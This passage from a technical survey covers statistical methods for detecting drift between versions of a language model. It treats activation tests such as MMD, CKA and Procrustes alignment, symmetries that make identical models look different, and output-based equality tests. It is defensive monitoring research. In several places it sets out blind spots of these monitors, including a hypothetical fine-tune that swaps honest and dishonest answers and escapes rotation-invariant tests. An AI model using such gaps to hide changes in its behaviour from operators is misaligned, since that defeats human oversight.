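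If the coordinates are uncorrelated but their variances differ, the sum of the squared variances replaces $d$ in the formula for $S$. One coordinate with a large variance can therefore hide shifts in all the others. The usual remedy is to standardize each coordinate by dividing it by its standard deviation. The table applies the formula to 4,096 coordinates, 500 activations per sample and a shift of 0.5 in a single coordinate.

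| Variances | Coordinate that shifts | Signal, raw | Signal, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10,000, the rest 1 | One with variance 1 | 0.004 | 0.7 |
| Ten of 1, the rest 0.01 | One with variance 1 | 13.7 | 0.7 |
| Ten of 1, the rest 0.01 | One with variance 0.01 | 13.7 | 69 |

Standardizing restores the test's power in the first row. In the second row it removes nearly all of the power, because it amplifies the noise in 4,086 low-variance coordinates that contain no drift. In the third row, where the drift is in a low-variance coordinate, standardizing helps a great deal. An operator who doesn't know where to expect drift could run the test both with and without standardizing, each at half the significance level.

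Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates, as Hotelling's test does. This requires inverting the covariance matrix. With 500 activations per sample, the estimated matrix has rank at most 998, so it has no inverse when there are 4,096 coordinates. Even with slightly more activations than coordinates, the estimate is so poor that the power of Hotelling's test approaches its false alarm rate. Whitening is more practical if the operator can run the old model on many thousands of extra texts to estimate the covariance.

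### Low effective dimension

Data with thousands of coordinates may vary in far fewer directions. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, measured this on 384-dimensional embeddings of newsgroup posts. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular axes along which data vary most, needed 160 axes to capture 90 percent of the variance. But the estimated *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions one can move locally without leaving the data, was only about 8. The two numbers can differ when data lie near a curved surface, just as a coiled wire takes up three dimensions but one number is enough to locate a point along it. For encoders with 768 and 1,024 coordinates, the estimated intrinsic dimensions were 7 and 9.

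For such data, the intrinsic dimension can matter more than the number of coordinates. Cheng and Xie (2021) prove in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* that, if the densities are smooth enough, a kernel test on data near a surface of dimension $d$ has high power once the squared difference between the densities, integrated over the surface, exceeds a multiple of $n^{-4/(d+8)}$, where $n$ is the sample size. Under this guarantee, detecting an integrated squared difference half as large takes 16 times as much data when $d = 8$ and $2^{98}$ times as much when $d = 384$.

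The guarantee requires that noise off the surface be small and that the bandwidth shrink as the sample grows. The noise's standard deviation in each coordinate must be below roughly the bandwidth divided by the square root of the number of coordinates, which is 64 for 4,096 coordinates. On handwritten digits, Cheng and Xie got better results with bandwidths much smaller than the median distance.

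Kaleche found a large effect of this kind in embeddings, using a change that exactly preserved the mean and covariance. MMD distinguished changed from unchanged windows of 200 embeddings with an AUC of 0.60 at the median bandwidth and 1.00 at a quarter of that bandwidth or less. Kaleche also replaced a small share of each window with a tight cluster and searched for the best bandwidth. Over 26 runs, the median ratio of the best bandwidth to the cluster's radius was 1.12. Operators rarely know the size of the changed region in advance, so these results mainly support combining several bandwidths, including small ones.

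These measurements come from embeddings, and the activations of a large model may behave differently. Nghiem and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved average activations mostly along a few axes. That is encouraging, but it concerns the shifts between models, not the spread of activations within one.

### Reducing the dimension before testing

One remedy is to compress the data before testing. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of doing this on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They altered the new images with noise, rotations, adversarial changes or missing classes, and varied the share of affected images and the number of new samples. They then reduced each image to 32 numbers by PCA, random projection or an autoencoder, or to the ten class probabilities from an image classifier.

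They ran two tests on each representation: MMD and a simpler alternative that applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to every coordinate. The simpler method rejects only if at least one of the $K$ coordinates has a p-value below $\alpha/K$, the threshold set by the *Bonferroni correction* for running many tests. They also trained a classifier to separate old images from new. The table shows the share of shifts detected at the 5 percent level. They ran MMD on at most 1,000 samples because of the computation it requires.

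| Representation and test | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, coordinate by coordinate | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| PCA, coordinate by coordinate | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Raw pixels, coordinate by coordinate | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder with random weights, MMD | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |
| PCA, MMD | 0.38 | 0.55 | – |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 0.28 | 0.55 | – |
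| Classifier trained on old against new | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Compressing the data with PCA clearly helped MMD at 100 samples but gave it no advantage at 1,000. With 10,000 samples, testing each pixel separately worked better than testing the principal components, presumably because PCA had discarded some of the evidence. Weak shifts were hard to detect with every method. With 1,000 samples, the best method detected a shift 84 percent of the time when it affected all the images, but 54 percent of the time when it affected only 10 percent of them.

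The ranking has limited use for internal drift, because the top-ranked representation was a model's output, which a change in activations may not have affected yet. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, any compression maps many inputs to the same result, so some changes must become undetectable. PCA fitted to old activations keeps the directions in which those activations varied most. If drift appears in a direction that previously varied little, PCA will probably discard it.

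Experiments on text show a smaller loss of this kind. *Detecting Covariate Drift in Text Data Using Document Embeddings and Dimensionality Reduction* (Sodar and Sekseria, 2023) used news articles without sports as the reference and added sports articles to the new samples. When 10 percent of the new articles were about sports, the coordinate-by-coordinate test on one type of embedding gave an average p-value of 0.01 without PCA and 0.05 with it.

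Fitting a representation to the reference data can produce false alarms. In the same study, MMD with another embedding gave p-values of about zero even when no sports articles were present. This probably happened because Sodar and Sekseria fitted the embedding to the reference articles, so it represented those differently from unseen ones. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting on one part of the old data and testing on another.

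### Testing sparse features one at a time

Testing each coordinate separately works well when the drift is concentrated in a few coordinates and badly when it is spread over many. In the worked example, with a Bonferroni correction for 4,096 coordinates, the test reports drift only if some coordinate's mean differs by at least about 4.4 standard errors. The test almost always detects the shift if it is all in one coordinate, where it amounts to 7.9 standard errors, but almost never if it is spread evenly, because each coordinate then moves by only 0.12 standard errors.

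Sparse autoencoders might concentrate the drift in a few features. *LatentDiff* (2026) compares two image collections by passing both through the same sparse autoencoder and measuring how much each feature's distribution differs between them. *From Weights to Features* (2026) follows language models through fine-tuning and defines a feature's drift as the average size of its change on the same texts. Testing 131,000 features raises the Bonferroni threshold only modestly, from 4.4 to about 5.1 standard errors.

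A bigger worry is that the features may miss the change. An autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, and drift in the part it fails to reconstruct doesn't appear in any feature. It also can't have a feature for something the model learned after the autoencoder was trained. Even existing features may transfer poorly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), probes built on sparse features often did worse than ordinary linear probes when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, such as in language.

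### Nearest-neighbor tests

Another family of tests depends only on which points are closest, not on how far apart they are. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) describes a test that pools the samples, finds the nearest neighbors of each old point, and counts how many of them are also old. With 250 points in each sample and one neighbor per point, the expected count without drift is $250 \times 249/499 \approx 125$. A much higher count suggests that the old points cluster apart from the new ones.

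Zakharov and colleagues tried the test on normal distributions with 2 to 2,500 dimensions. For shifts in the mean, it had less power than MMD. For increases in variance, it had more power than any competing test, while an older version that also counts new points with new neighbors lost nearly all its power. In high dimensions, points from the wider distribution are farther from one another than from points of the narrower one. If the new distribution is wider, almost every point, old or new, has an old nearest neighbor. The number of old points with old neighbors rises from 125 to about 250, and the number of new points with new neighbors falls to about 0, so their sum barely changes.

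By the same reasoning, the test would miss a change to a narrower distribution. Almost every old point would have a neighbor from the new sample, so the count would fall toward zero, and the test rejects only for high counts. Zakharov and colleagues simulated only increases in variance. Running the test again with the two samples swapped, and correcting for multiple testing, should detect the narrowing.

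On real text embeddings, the test's threshold formula gave unreliable false alarm rates. Setting the threshold by shuffling the labels brought the rates close to 5 percent. The evidence from activations is weaker. Zakharov and colleagues compared the token activations of a prompt and its response, hoping that a large difference would indicate a fabricated answer. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.78 over two models and three datasets, against 0.53 to 0.73 for MMD. These comparisons were within single conversations, so they provide little evidence about drift between versions.

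### The shape of the point cloud

Drift can rearrange a cloud of points without moving its center. Persistent homology describes the cloud's shape by connecting all pairs of points closer than some distance, then gradually increasing that distance. As it grows, separate clusters merge, and loops appear and later fill in. The analyst records the distances at which each cluster or loop appears and disappears, and compares these records between samples. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) applies the method to activations.

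Results for drift detection conflict. In *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, Yang rearranged embeddings while keeping their average exactly fixed. Comparing the distances at which clusters merged gave an AUC of 0.858, against 0.782 for MMD, the best of six conventional methods. When Yang instead changed the proportions of subtopics, conventional methods did better. This makes sense because the clusters can stay in place while their sizes change.

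Kaleche found no such advantage. On the change that preserved mean and covariance, one summary of the persistent homology detected 75 percent of cases at a 1 percent false alarm rate, while another summary of the same records detected none. MMD with a well-chosen bandwidth detected all of them in about a fifth of the computing time, and kurtosis, a measure based on fourth powers, did so in about a hundredth. When Kaleche optimized the change to preserve kurtosis and nearest-neighbor distances as well, the AUC fell to about 0.6 for both persistent homology and kurtosis but remained 1.00 for MMD. If Yang's MMD used the median bandwidth, a smaller one might have removed the advantage there too.

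Persistent homology also cannot detect when every new point has moved by the same vector, however large, because it uses only the distances within each sample. It should therefore accompany a test of the means, not replace it. It cannot detect a rotation of all the new points either, which is an advantage when the rotation is harmless.

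## Why identical models can have different activations

MMD, classifier tests and probes all compare each coordinate of the old activations with the same coordinate of the new ones. This makes sense only if that coordinate has the same role in both models. Identical behavior doesn't guarantee that, because many sets of weights compute exactly the same function but produce different intermediate activations.

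### Reordering, rescaling and rotating

Suppose a layer computes $h = \phi(W_1 x + b)$, where $\phi$ applies the same function to every coordinate, and the next layer starts by computing $W_2 h$. The coordinates of $h$ are the layer's *hidden units*. To swap two of them, we swap the corresponding rows of $W_1$, entries of $b$ and columns of $W_2$. The product $W_2 h$ then adds the same terms in a different order, so every output stays the same. This works for any such $\phi$, and a layer with ten hidden units has more than 3.6 million possible orderings.

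Whether a hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the model's output depends on $\phi$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Dividing the unit's outgoing weights by 10 then cancels the change. Smoother functions such as GELU lack this property. But many language models have gated layers, where each hidden unit is the product of two numbers and only one of them has passed through $\phi$. Rescaling the other number leaves the layer's output unchanged if the outgoing weights are divided by the same factor.

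Rotation fails inside such a layer because $\phi$ acts on each coordinate separately. It works on the *residual stream*, the vector that runs through a transformer and that each attention or feed-forward block reads and adds to. Before each block reads it, a normalization step such as RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square. An orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates vectors and may also reflect them, doesn't change a vector's length. Rotating, normalizing and rotating back therefore gives the same result as normalizing alone:

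$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(xQ)\,Q^\top = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x).$$

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can rotate a whole transformer in this way:

1. Multiply the table of starting vectors by $Q$, so that the residual stream begins rotated.
2. Multiply each block's input weights by $Q^\top$, so that the block computes with the same numbers as before.
3. Multiply each block's output weights and biases by $Q$, so that what it adds to the stream is rotated too.
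4. Multiply the final matrix, which turns the last vector into next-token scores, by $Q^\top$.

*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) confirms that rotating the input to an attention block rotates its output. A general invertible matrix can't replace the rotation because, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) points out, scaling a vector to length one commutes with rotations but not with arbitrary linear maps.

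RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. A rotation would disturb this step, so one first has to move the scales into the next weight matrix. LayerNorm, an older normalization, subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so arbitrary rotations no longer work. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by moving the subtraction into the neighboring weights, so that the model can use RMSNorm and still compute the same outputs.

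| Change | Where it leaves every output the same |
|---|---|
| Reordering hidden units | Any layer that applies one function to every coordinate |
| Rescaling a hidden unit | ReLU units, and gated units through the factor that skips $\phi$ |
| Rotating the residual stream | Transformers with RMSNorm, once the learned scales are in the weights; transformers with LayerNorm after rewriting |
| Rescaling the whole residual stream | Transformers with RMSNorm, because *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that its output ignores the scale of its input |

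On real hardware, rounding makes the outputs differ slightly. The last row also leaves out a tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero.

Engineers sometimes rotate models on purpose. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the residual stream onto its principal components and delete the smallest ones, which shrinks the model. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models to run them with four-bit numbers, since rotation spreads out the very large coordinates that make rounding inaccurate. An operator who adopts such a method should expect activations to change almost completely, even if the answers barely change.

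### A rotation in two dimensions

Suppose an old model's activations cluster tightly around $(1, 0)$, and the next layer computes $3h_1 + 2h_2$, which equals 3 at that point. Someone rotates the activations by 90 degrees, so that $(h_1, h_2)$ becomes $(-h_2, h_1)$, and changes the next layer's weights from $(3, 2)$ to $(-2, 3)$. The new activations cluster around $(0, 1)$, where the next layer still computes 3. The two versions give the same output for every input, because $-2 \times (-h_2) + 3h_1 = 3h_1 + 2h_2$.

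The tests nevertheless indicate a drastic change. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.5, points in the same cluster have a similarity of nearly 1 and points in different clusters a similarity of $e^{-4} \approx 0.02$. The squared MMD is therefore about 1.96, close to its maximum of 2. A classifier separates old activations from new ones with 100 percent accuracy. The reading of a probe along the first axis falls from 1 to 0, as it would if the property it measures had disappeared.

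A Gaussian kernel depends only on the distance between two points, so rotating both samples together leaves MMD unchanged. Rotating only one sample preserves the similarities within it but changes those between old and new points. The tests correctly detect a difference in the activations, but this difference doesn't show that the model behaves differently.

### Separately trained models and fine-tunes

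*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that two models that start from different random weights have "no natural correspondence between hidden neurons", so nothing makes unit 17 of one model resemble unit 17 of the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument for rotations. If the random starting weights favor no direction, gradient descent is as likely to follow any rotated version of a training run as the original. With Adam, the optimizer most language model developers use, this argument holds only roughly for rotations because Adam adapts its steps to each coordinate, but it still holds for reorderings of the units. Raw MMD between two separately trained models is therefore close to meaningless.

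Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights, and little pushes the model toward a rotated copy of itself. A rotation doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Larger steps and Adam can still cause some rotation, so the size of the effect has to be measured.

The most direct evidence against a general rotation is the high cosine similarity Chopra found between the activations of fine-tuned Gemma models and those of their parent. Chopra adjusted all the weights, using 2,000 examples for three of the tasks and 50 for the fourth. After training, the similarity was at least 0.996 at layer 7 and between 0.960 and 0.980 at layer 22 for the three larger tasks. These activations have 1,152 coordinates, so a random rotation would typically give a cosine of about ±0.03. Because large coordinates can dominate a cosine, the result rules out a general rotation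 but not one confined to the small coordinates.

A random rotation would have made old probes useless, but in Shire and Kim's comparisons of public model releases, the probes ranked prompts almost as well as before. The directions that Tsatsos measured also turned far less than 90 degrees, the typical angle between unrelated directions.

Heavier fine-tuning can change activations much more. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained small transformers on Wikipedia and then fine-tuned all their weights to find the answer to a question within a sentence. Early layers changed little, but in the deeper layers a similarity index that ignores rotations fell from 1 to between 0.25 and 0.49, so fine-tuning had reorganized the activations, not just rotated them. These models had at most 57 million parameters outside their embeddings, and the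 new task was very different from next-token prediction, so the result may not generalize to routine updates of large models.

Direct comparison is therefore a reasonable default for ordinary fine-tunes of a known parent. If the developer has retrained the model from scratch or compressed it with a rotation, the comparison needs a method that ignores harmless changes of coordinates. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) divides these methods into those that align one model's coordinates with the other's and those that compare the internal structure of each set of activations.

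### Aligning one model with the other

Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation that brings the new activations as close as possible to the old ones. Let $X$ hold the old model's activations for a set of anchor prompts, one row per prompt, and let $Y$ hold the new model's activations for the same prompts. The method minimizes the sum of squared differences $\|X - YR\|_F^2$ over all orthogonal matrices $R$. As *Geometric Stability* (2026) describes, the solution comes from a singular value decomposition:

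$$Y^\top X = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad R^* = UV^\top.$$

In the two-dimensional example, $R^*$ turns the new cluster back onto $(1, 0)$. The analyst then applies $R^*$ to the new activations for a different set of prompts and runs MMD, a classifier test or an old probe on the result.

The anchor prompts can't also serve as test prompts, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million degrees of freedom and can align the anchors even when the models are unrelated. For example, if two models' activations were pure noise, the activation vectors would be almost perpendicular to each other and almost equal in length, so a rotation could carry one model's set nearly onto the other's. With 250 anchors, the average cosine between matching anchors would be about 0.98 after alignment, compared with about 0 on new prompts.

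If the new model's activations are an exact rotation of the old model's, the method recovers the rotation exactly once the anchor activations span the space, which takes about as many independent anchor activations as there are coordinates. With fewer anchors, part of the rotation remains undetermined, and a harmless rotation can still make the test report drift. Anchors need no labels, so an operator can take them from any large collection of text. Reducing both sets of activations to a few dozen principal components first lowers the number of anchors needed but discards any information outside those components.

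Standard alignment methods also subtract each model's average activation before aligning. In a drift test, this would erase any shift in the average, which is often the easiest drift to detect and the only kind Nghiem and colleagues' monitor used. The rotations of the residual stream described above don't move the origin, so a drift test can skip the subtraction.

Alignment removes any real change that is a rotation. It also reduces other changes, because the rotation is chosen to make the difference between the activations as small as possible. A useful check is to measure that difference on the test prompts with and without alignment. If alignment barely reduces it, the coordinates were probably already comparable, and the direct test, without alignment, is better.

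The distance that remains between two sets of points after the best rotation measures how dissimilar they are. *Shape metrics* are distances of this type that are zero when an allowed transformation, such as a rotation, carries one set onto the other. They satisfy the triangle inequality, so a model that moves by at most 0.01 at each of ten checkpoints has moved by at most 0.1 in total.

### Centered kernel alignment

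Centered kernel alignment (CKA) needs no alignment step, because it compares how similar each model's activations are to one another. For every pair of prompts, the analyst computes the inner product of their activations in the old model and again in the new one, then measures how well the two tables of similarities match. With the column averages subtracted from $X$ and $Y$, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

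It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if no feature of one model correlates with any feature of the other. Rotating either model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not change it.

Kornblith and colleagues popularized CKA as an alternative to canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds directions in the two models' activations along which the values correlate as strongly as possible. Applying an invertible linear transformation to either model's activations doesn't change the CCA result. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any index with this property gives the same result for all activations with at least as many coordinates as prompts, provided the prompts' activation vectors are linearly independent. With 500 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, CCA would then find a perfect match between any two models.

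CKA has a milder version of the same problem. For two unrelated sets of random activations with $n$ prompts and $d$ independent coordinates, it averages roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 500 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, that is about 0.89, which someone might easily mistake for strong similarity. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a debiased version for this situation.

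CKA also discards too much information for detecting drift. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, CKA stays at exactly 1 because it subtracts the averages. It also responds weakly to small changes, which an operator needs to detect to catch drift early. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) shows that the first-order effects of a perturbation cancel, so halving a small change in the activations reduces the fall in CKA to about a quarter of its size.

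Directions with high variance also dominate CKA. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated components with variances of 100 and 1, and the new model replaces the lower-variance component with unrelated noise of the same variance. CKA falls only to 0.9999, while normalized Bures similarity, a score related to Procrustes alignment, falls to 0.990. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains that CKA depends on the square of a component's variance, while normalized Bures similarity depends on the variance itself.

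A single value for all prompts also doesn't show which prompts' representations changed. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) computes a related index for each input by comparing its similarities to all other inputs in one model with those in the other. Rotations don't affect this index either, so an operator could use it to find the prompts whose representations moved most relative to the rest.

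### Which indices follow behavior

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether these indices respond to changes that matter and not to others. They removed principal components from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once an index measured it as larger than the difference between two models trained from different random starts. CKA detected the change only after they had removed 97 percent of the components, when the accuracy of a probe for positive or negative sentiment had fallen from 80 to 63 percent, where chance is 50. The Procrustes distance detected the change at about 85 percent removed, with accuracy down to 70 percent, and PWCCA, a weighted form of CCA, detected it at about 55 percent, with accuracy at 75 percent.

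PWCCA had the opposite weakness, in that it was too sensitive to the random start. It put layer 7 of one BERT model farther from layer 7 of another, trained from a different random start, than from any other layer of the first model. An index this sensitive would raise constant alarms about retrained models.

Ding and colleagues then computed the distance between each model's activations and those of the most accurate model, and correlated these distances with the differences in accuracy. The table shows the rank correlations. A value of 1 would mean that larger distances always went with larger differences in accuracy.

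| What varied, and how they measured accuracy | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer; probe for answers to questions | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Random start and deleted components; sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed; sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds; antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
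| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds; numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The experiment in the third row most resembles drift between versions. Ding and colleagues took 100 fine-tuned copies of one BERT model that performed about equally well on ordinary data but very differently on sentence pairs designed to mislead. The distances, computed only on ordinary sentences, still gave some indication of how the models would do on the misleading pairs. In the last two rows, where the models also differed in their original training, none of the indices was much use, possibly in part because accuracy varied less in those experiments.

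Procrustes was the most consistent of the three, though the comparison covered small models and only a few kinds of behavior. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, found little other research on whether similarity indices follow behavior. In another study it describes, Procrustes and CKA followed behavior more closely than CCA did.

CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the points move together, far away from the rest. If a share $\rho$ of at most half the points stays in place, linear CKA between the original and the changed set tends to

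$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of the points that stay}\|^2}{\text{mean squared length of all points}}\cdot\sqrt{D},$$

where $D$ is an estimate of how many dimensions the original points occupy. With $\rho = 0.1$, a ratio of one half and $D = 25$, the limit is 0.28. Yet if the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the movement, it has no effect on the output at all.

In one experiment, moving one class of images away from the others in an image classifier's last hidden layer reduced CKA to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier still sorted both the original and the changed activations with over 90 percent accuracy. Moving just one of 10,000 images far enough had a similar effect. In another experiment, a network was retrained to keep its answers while matching a chosen pattern of CKA values between its layers. Its accuracy went from 85.9 percent to between 85.3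 and 85.7 percent, even when the chosen patterns were pictures of a carrot or a Christmas tree.

Davari and colleagues note that not all of these transformations need occur in practice, and nobody trains a production model to produce chosen similarity scores. Outliers are a more realistic concern, because language models naturally produce a few enormous activations. CKA can fall sharply if one of them changes, but it stays near 1 if the same few dominate both versions, even when the other activations change. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that noise can also lower CKA between otherwise identical representations.

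### Comparing distances within each model

Another way to avoid depending on coordinates is to use only the distances between activations from the same model. With a fixed prompt set, the analyst can compute the distance between the activations for each pair of prompts, once in the old model and once in the new one, then compare the two sets of distances pair by pair. Like persistent homology, this comparison is unaffected by rotations, but it also misses a change that adds the same vector to every activation.

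Without matching prompts, the analyst doesn't know which entries to compare. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance solves this by searching for the best matching. A *coupling* $\pi$ pairs old points $x$ with new points $y$, possibly splitting a point's weight among several partners, and the distance is

$$\mathrm{GW}(P,Q) = \min_{\pi}\left(\iint \big|\,\|x-x'\| - \|y-y'\|\,\big|^2\, d\pi(x,y)\, d\pi(x',y')\right)^{1/2}.$$

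It is zero only if some distance-preserving map carries one distribution onto the other. In the two-dimensional example it would be zero.

Searching for a matching takes a lot of computation, and estimates are poor in high dimensions. *Discrete Gromov-Wasserstein Duality* (Rioux, Marks and colleagues, 2026) reviews an upper bound on the estimation error for a version with squared distances. The bound shrinks as $n^{-2/d}$ in $d > 4$ dimensions, so halving it takes 16 times as much data when $d = 8$ and $2^{2048}$ times as much when $d = 4{,}096$. As with Cheng and Xie's kernel test, it shrinks faster when the data have a lower intrinsic dimension. Rioux and colleagues' own test is for distributions on a finite set of points, such as graphs with a fixed number of nodes.

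A statistic that takes less compute compares the histograms of pairwise distances. It never exceeds the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, but it can be zero for sets that differ. The points 0, 1, 4, 10, 12, 17 on a line and the points 0, 1, 8, 11, 13, 17 have exactly the same 15 pairwise distances, yet no shift or reflection carries one set onto the other. *Distance-Matrix Wasserstein Statistics for Scalable Gromov-Wasserstein Learning* (Xu and Wu, 2026) recovers more of the structure by sampling several points at a time and comparing the resulting tables of distances. Even with three points at a time, these tables contain information about triangles that the histogram of pairwise distances loses.

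The usual permutation test doesn't work with these statistics. Its null hypothesis is $P = Q$, but here the null is that $P$ and $Q$ are equal up to a rotation. Under this null, old and new points may lie in different parts of the space, so they aren't exchangeable. Xu and Wu's permutation test shuffles whole sets of points instead, so an operator would need several old models and several new ones to reach a low p-value.

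Other tests set their thresholds differently. *Gromov-Wasserstein Distance based Object Matching* (2020) derives the large-sample distribution of a statistic based on distance histograms, and *Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenter Surrogates* (2026) extends this approach to several objects and applies it to protein structures. *The DTM-signature for a geometric comparison of metric-measure spaces from samples* (2017) uses a bootstrap, which estimates chance variation by resampling the data. These methods come from the study of shapes, and it is uncertain how well they work on language model activations.

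*Relative representations* also use comparisons within each model, but they still give each prompt a vector that ordinary tests can handle. The analyst picks anchor prompts and describes every other activation by its cosine similarity to each anchor's activation in the same model. Suppose two anchors have activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a test prompt has activation $(0.6, 0.8)$. The test prompt's relative representation is also $(0.6, 0.8)$. A 90-degree rotation moves the anchors to $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ and the test prompt to $(-0.8, 0.6)$, but the two cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8. MMD or a classifier can then compare the relative representations from the old and new versions of the model.

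This method ignores the lengths of activations and any movement that leaves their angles to the anchors unchanged. Also, if the activation for one anchor prompt changes in the new model, the corresponding coordinate changes for every test prompt, so a test may indicate widespread drift when only that anchor has moved.

### When a rotation changes behavior

A rotation or reflection is harmless only if the later weights compensate for it, and all these remedies assume that they do. Suppose a model represents honest answers at $(1, 0)$ and dishonest ones at $(0, 1)$, and the next layer computes $h_1 - h_2$, which must be positive for the model to give the answer. Fine-tuning swaps the two positions but leaves the next layer unchanged, so the model now withholds honest answers and gives dishonest ones. The swap is a reflection, so Procrustes alignment removes it, CKA is 1, and no pairwise distance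 or relative representation changes. MMD also fails to detect it if the sample contains equally many answers of each type. A paired comparison would detect the swap, and so would the old probe, whose score for honest answers falls from 1 to 0.

The same fall occurred in the first example, where it was harmless. The activations of the honest answers move from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ in both cases, and only the next layer's weights differ, so collecting more activations can't determine which transformations a test should ignore. A test that ignores none will raise alarms about harmless changes of coordinates, while one that ignores all rotations will miss reversals like this one.

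An operator who has both sets of weights can run a stronger check. If the new model is an exact rotation of the old one, the estimated $R^*$ must also turn every new weight matrix into the corresponding old one, following the four steps above. This check covers all possible inputs, and in the example of the swapped answers it fails at the next layer. If the model has been fine-tuned as well as rotated, the match is only approximate, and the operator has to judge how large a mismatch to accept. Embedding the models' answers with a fixed outside encoder avoids the problem of coordinates, but it can detect only changes that affect the answers.

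## Tests on model outputs

A customer of a hosted model cannot read its weights or activations but can run a two-sample test on its answers. The customer sends the same prompts on two dates, collects several answers to each, and compares the two collections. Because the test uses only the answers, rotating or reordering the model's internal coordinates does not affect it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the customer can instead generate the first collection from them to check whether a service runs the model it advertises.

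The null hypothesis is that $P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$ for every prompt $x$ in the set, where $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of old and new answers $y$. The test needs several answers per prompt because most services sample each token from the model's probabilities, so even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt.

The answers can also be compared by embedding them all with one fixed encoder $e$ and running MMD or a classifier test on the vectors. The test then compares the distributions of $e(y)$ instead of $y$. It cannot detect a change from one answer to another with the same vector, and it needs far more data if the vectors are close. An encoder trained to match texts by topic may place "take 5 mg" very near "take 50 mg", and one that reads only the first 512 tokens misses any change after that. *KBF* (2026) similarly objects that ZeroPrint's results depend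 on the choice of encoder. ZeroPrint compares services by how the embeddings of their answers change when the prompts are paraphrased.

### Kernels for text

A kernel that works on the text itself needs no encoder. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, carried out the first large application of MMD to language model services. Their kernel is zero for answers to different prompts. For answers to the same prompt, they compared several options:

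- The **equality kernel** is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise.
- The **all-substrings kernel** counts the substrings that the answers share.
- The **Hamming kernel** counts the positions at which both answers have the same token.
- The **Levenshtein kernel** falls exponentially with the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other.

The equality and all-substrings kernels can detect any difference with enough data. But two sampled answers of 50 tokens are rarely identical, so the equality kernel is zero for nearly all pairs. The Hamming kernel counts partial matches, but it misses some differences however much data there is, because its mean embedding contains only the probability of each token at each position. Suppose an old model answers "yes, always" half the time and "no, never" the other half, and a new one answers "yes, never" half the time and "no, always"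 the other half. The two models never give the same answer, but each word is equally common in its position under both, so the Hamming MMD is zero.

The Hamming kernel worked best in experiments by Gao and colleagues, who sampled ten continuations of up to 50 tokens for each of 25 Wikipedia passages. They compared full-precision models with quantized versions and with versions that watermark their text by adding a hidden statistical pattern that identifies it as machine-written. The Hamming test had a median power of 77.4 percent at the 5 percent level. On Llama-3 8B, it detected 4-bit quantization, 8-bit quantization and watermarking 79 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 16 percent for the Levenshtein kernel.

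The median hides large differences between models. The table shows the Hamming test's power in percent.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100 | 93 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62 | 100 | 8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43 | 12 | 6 |

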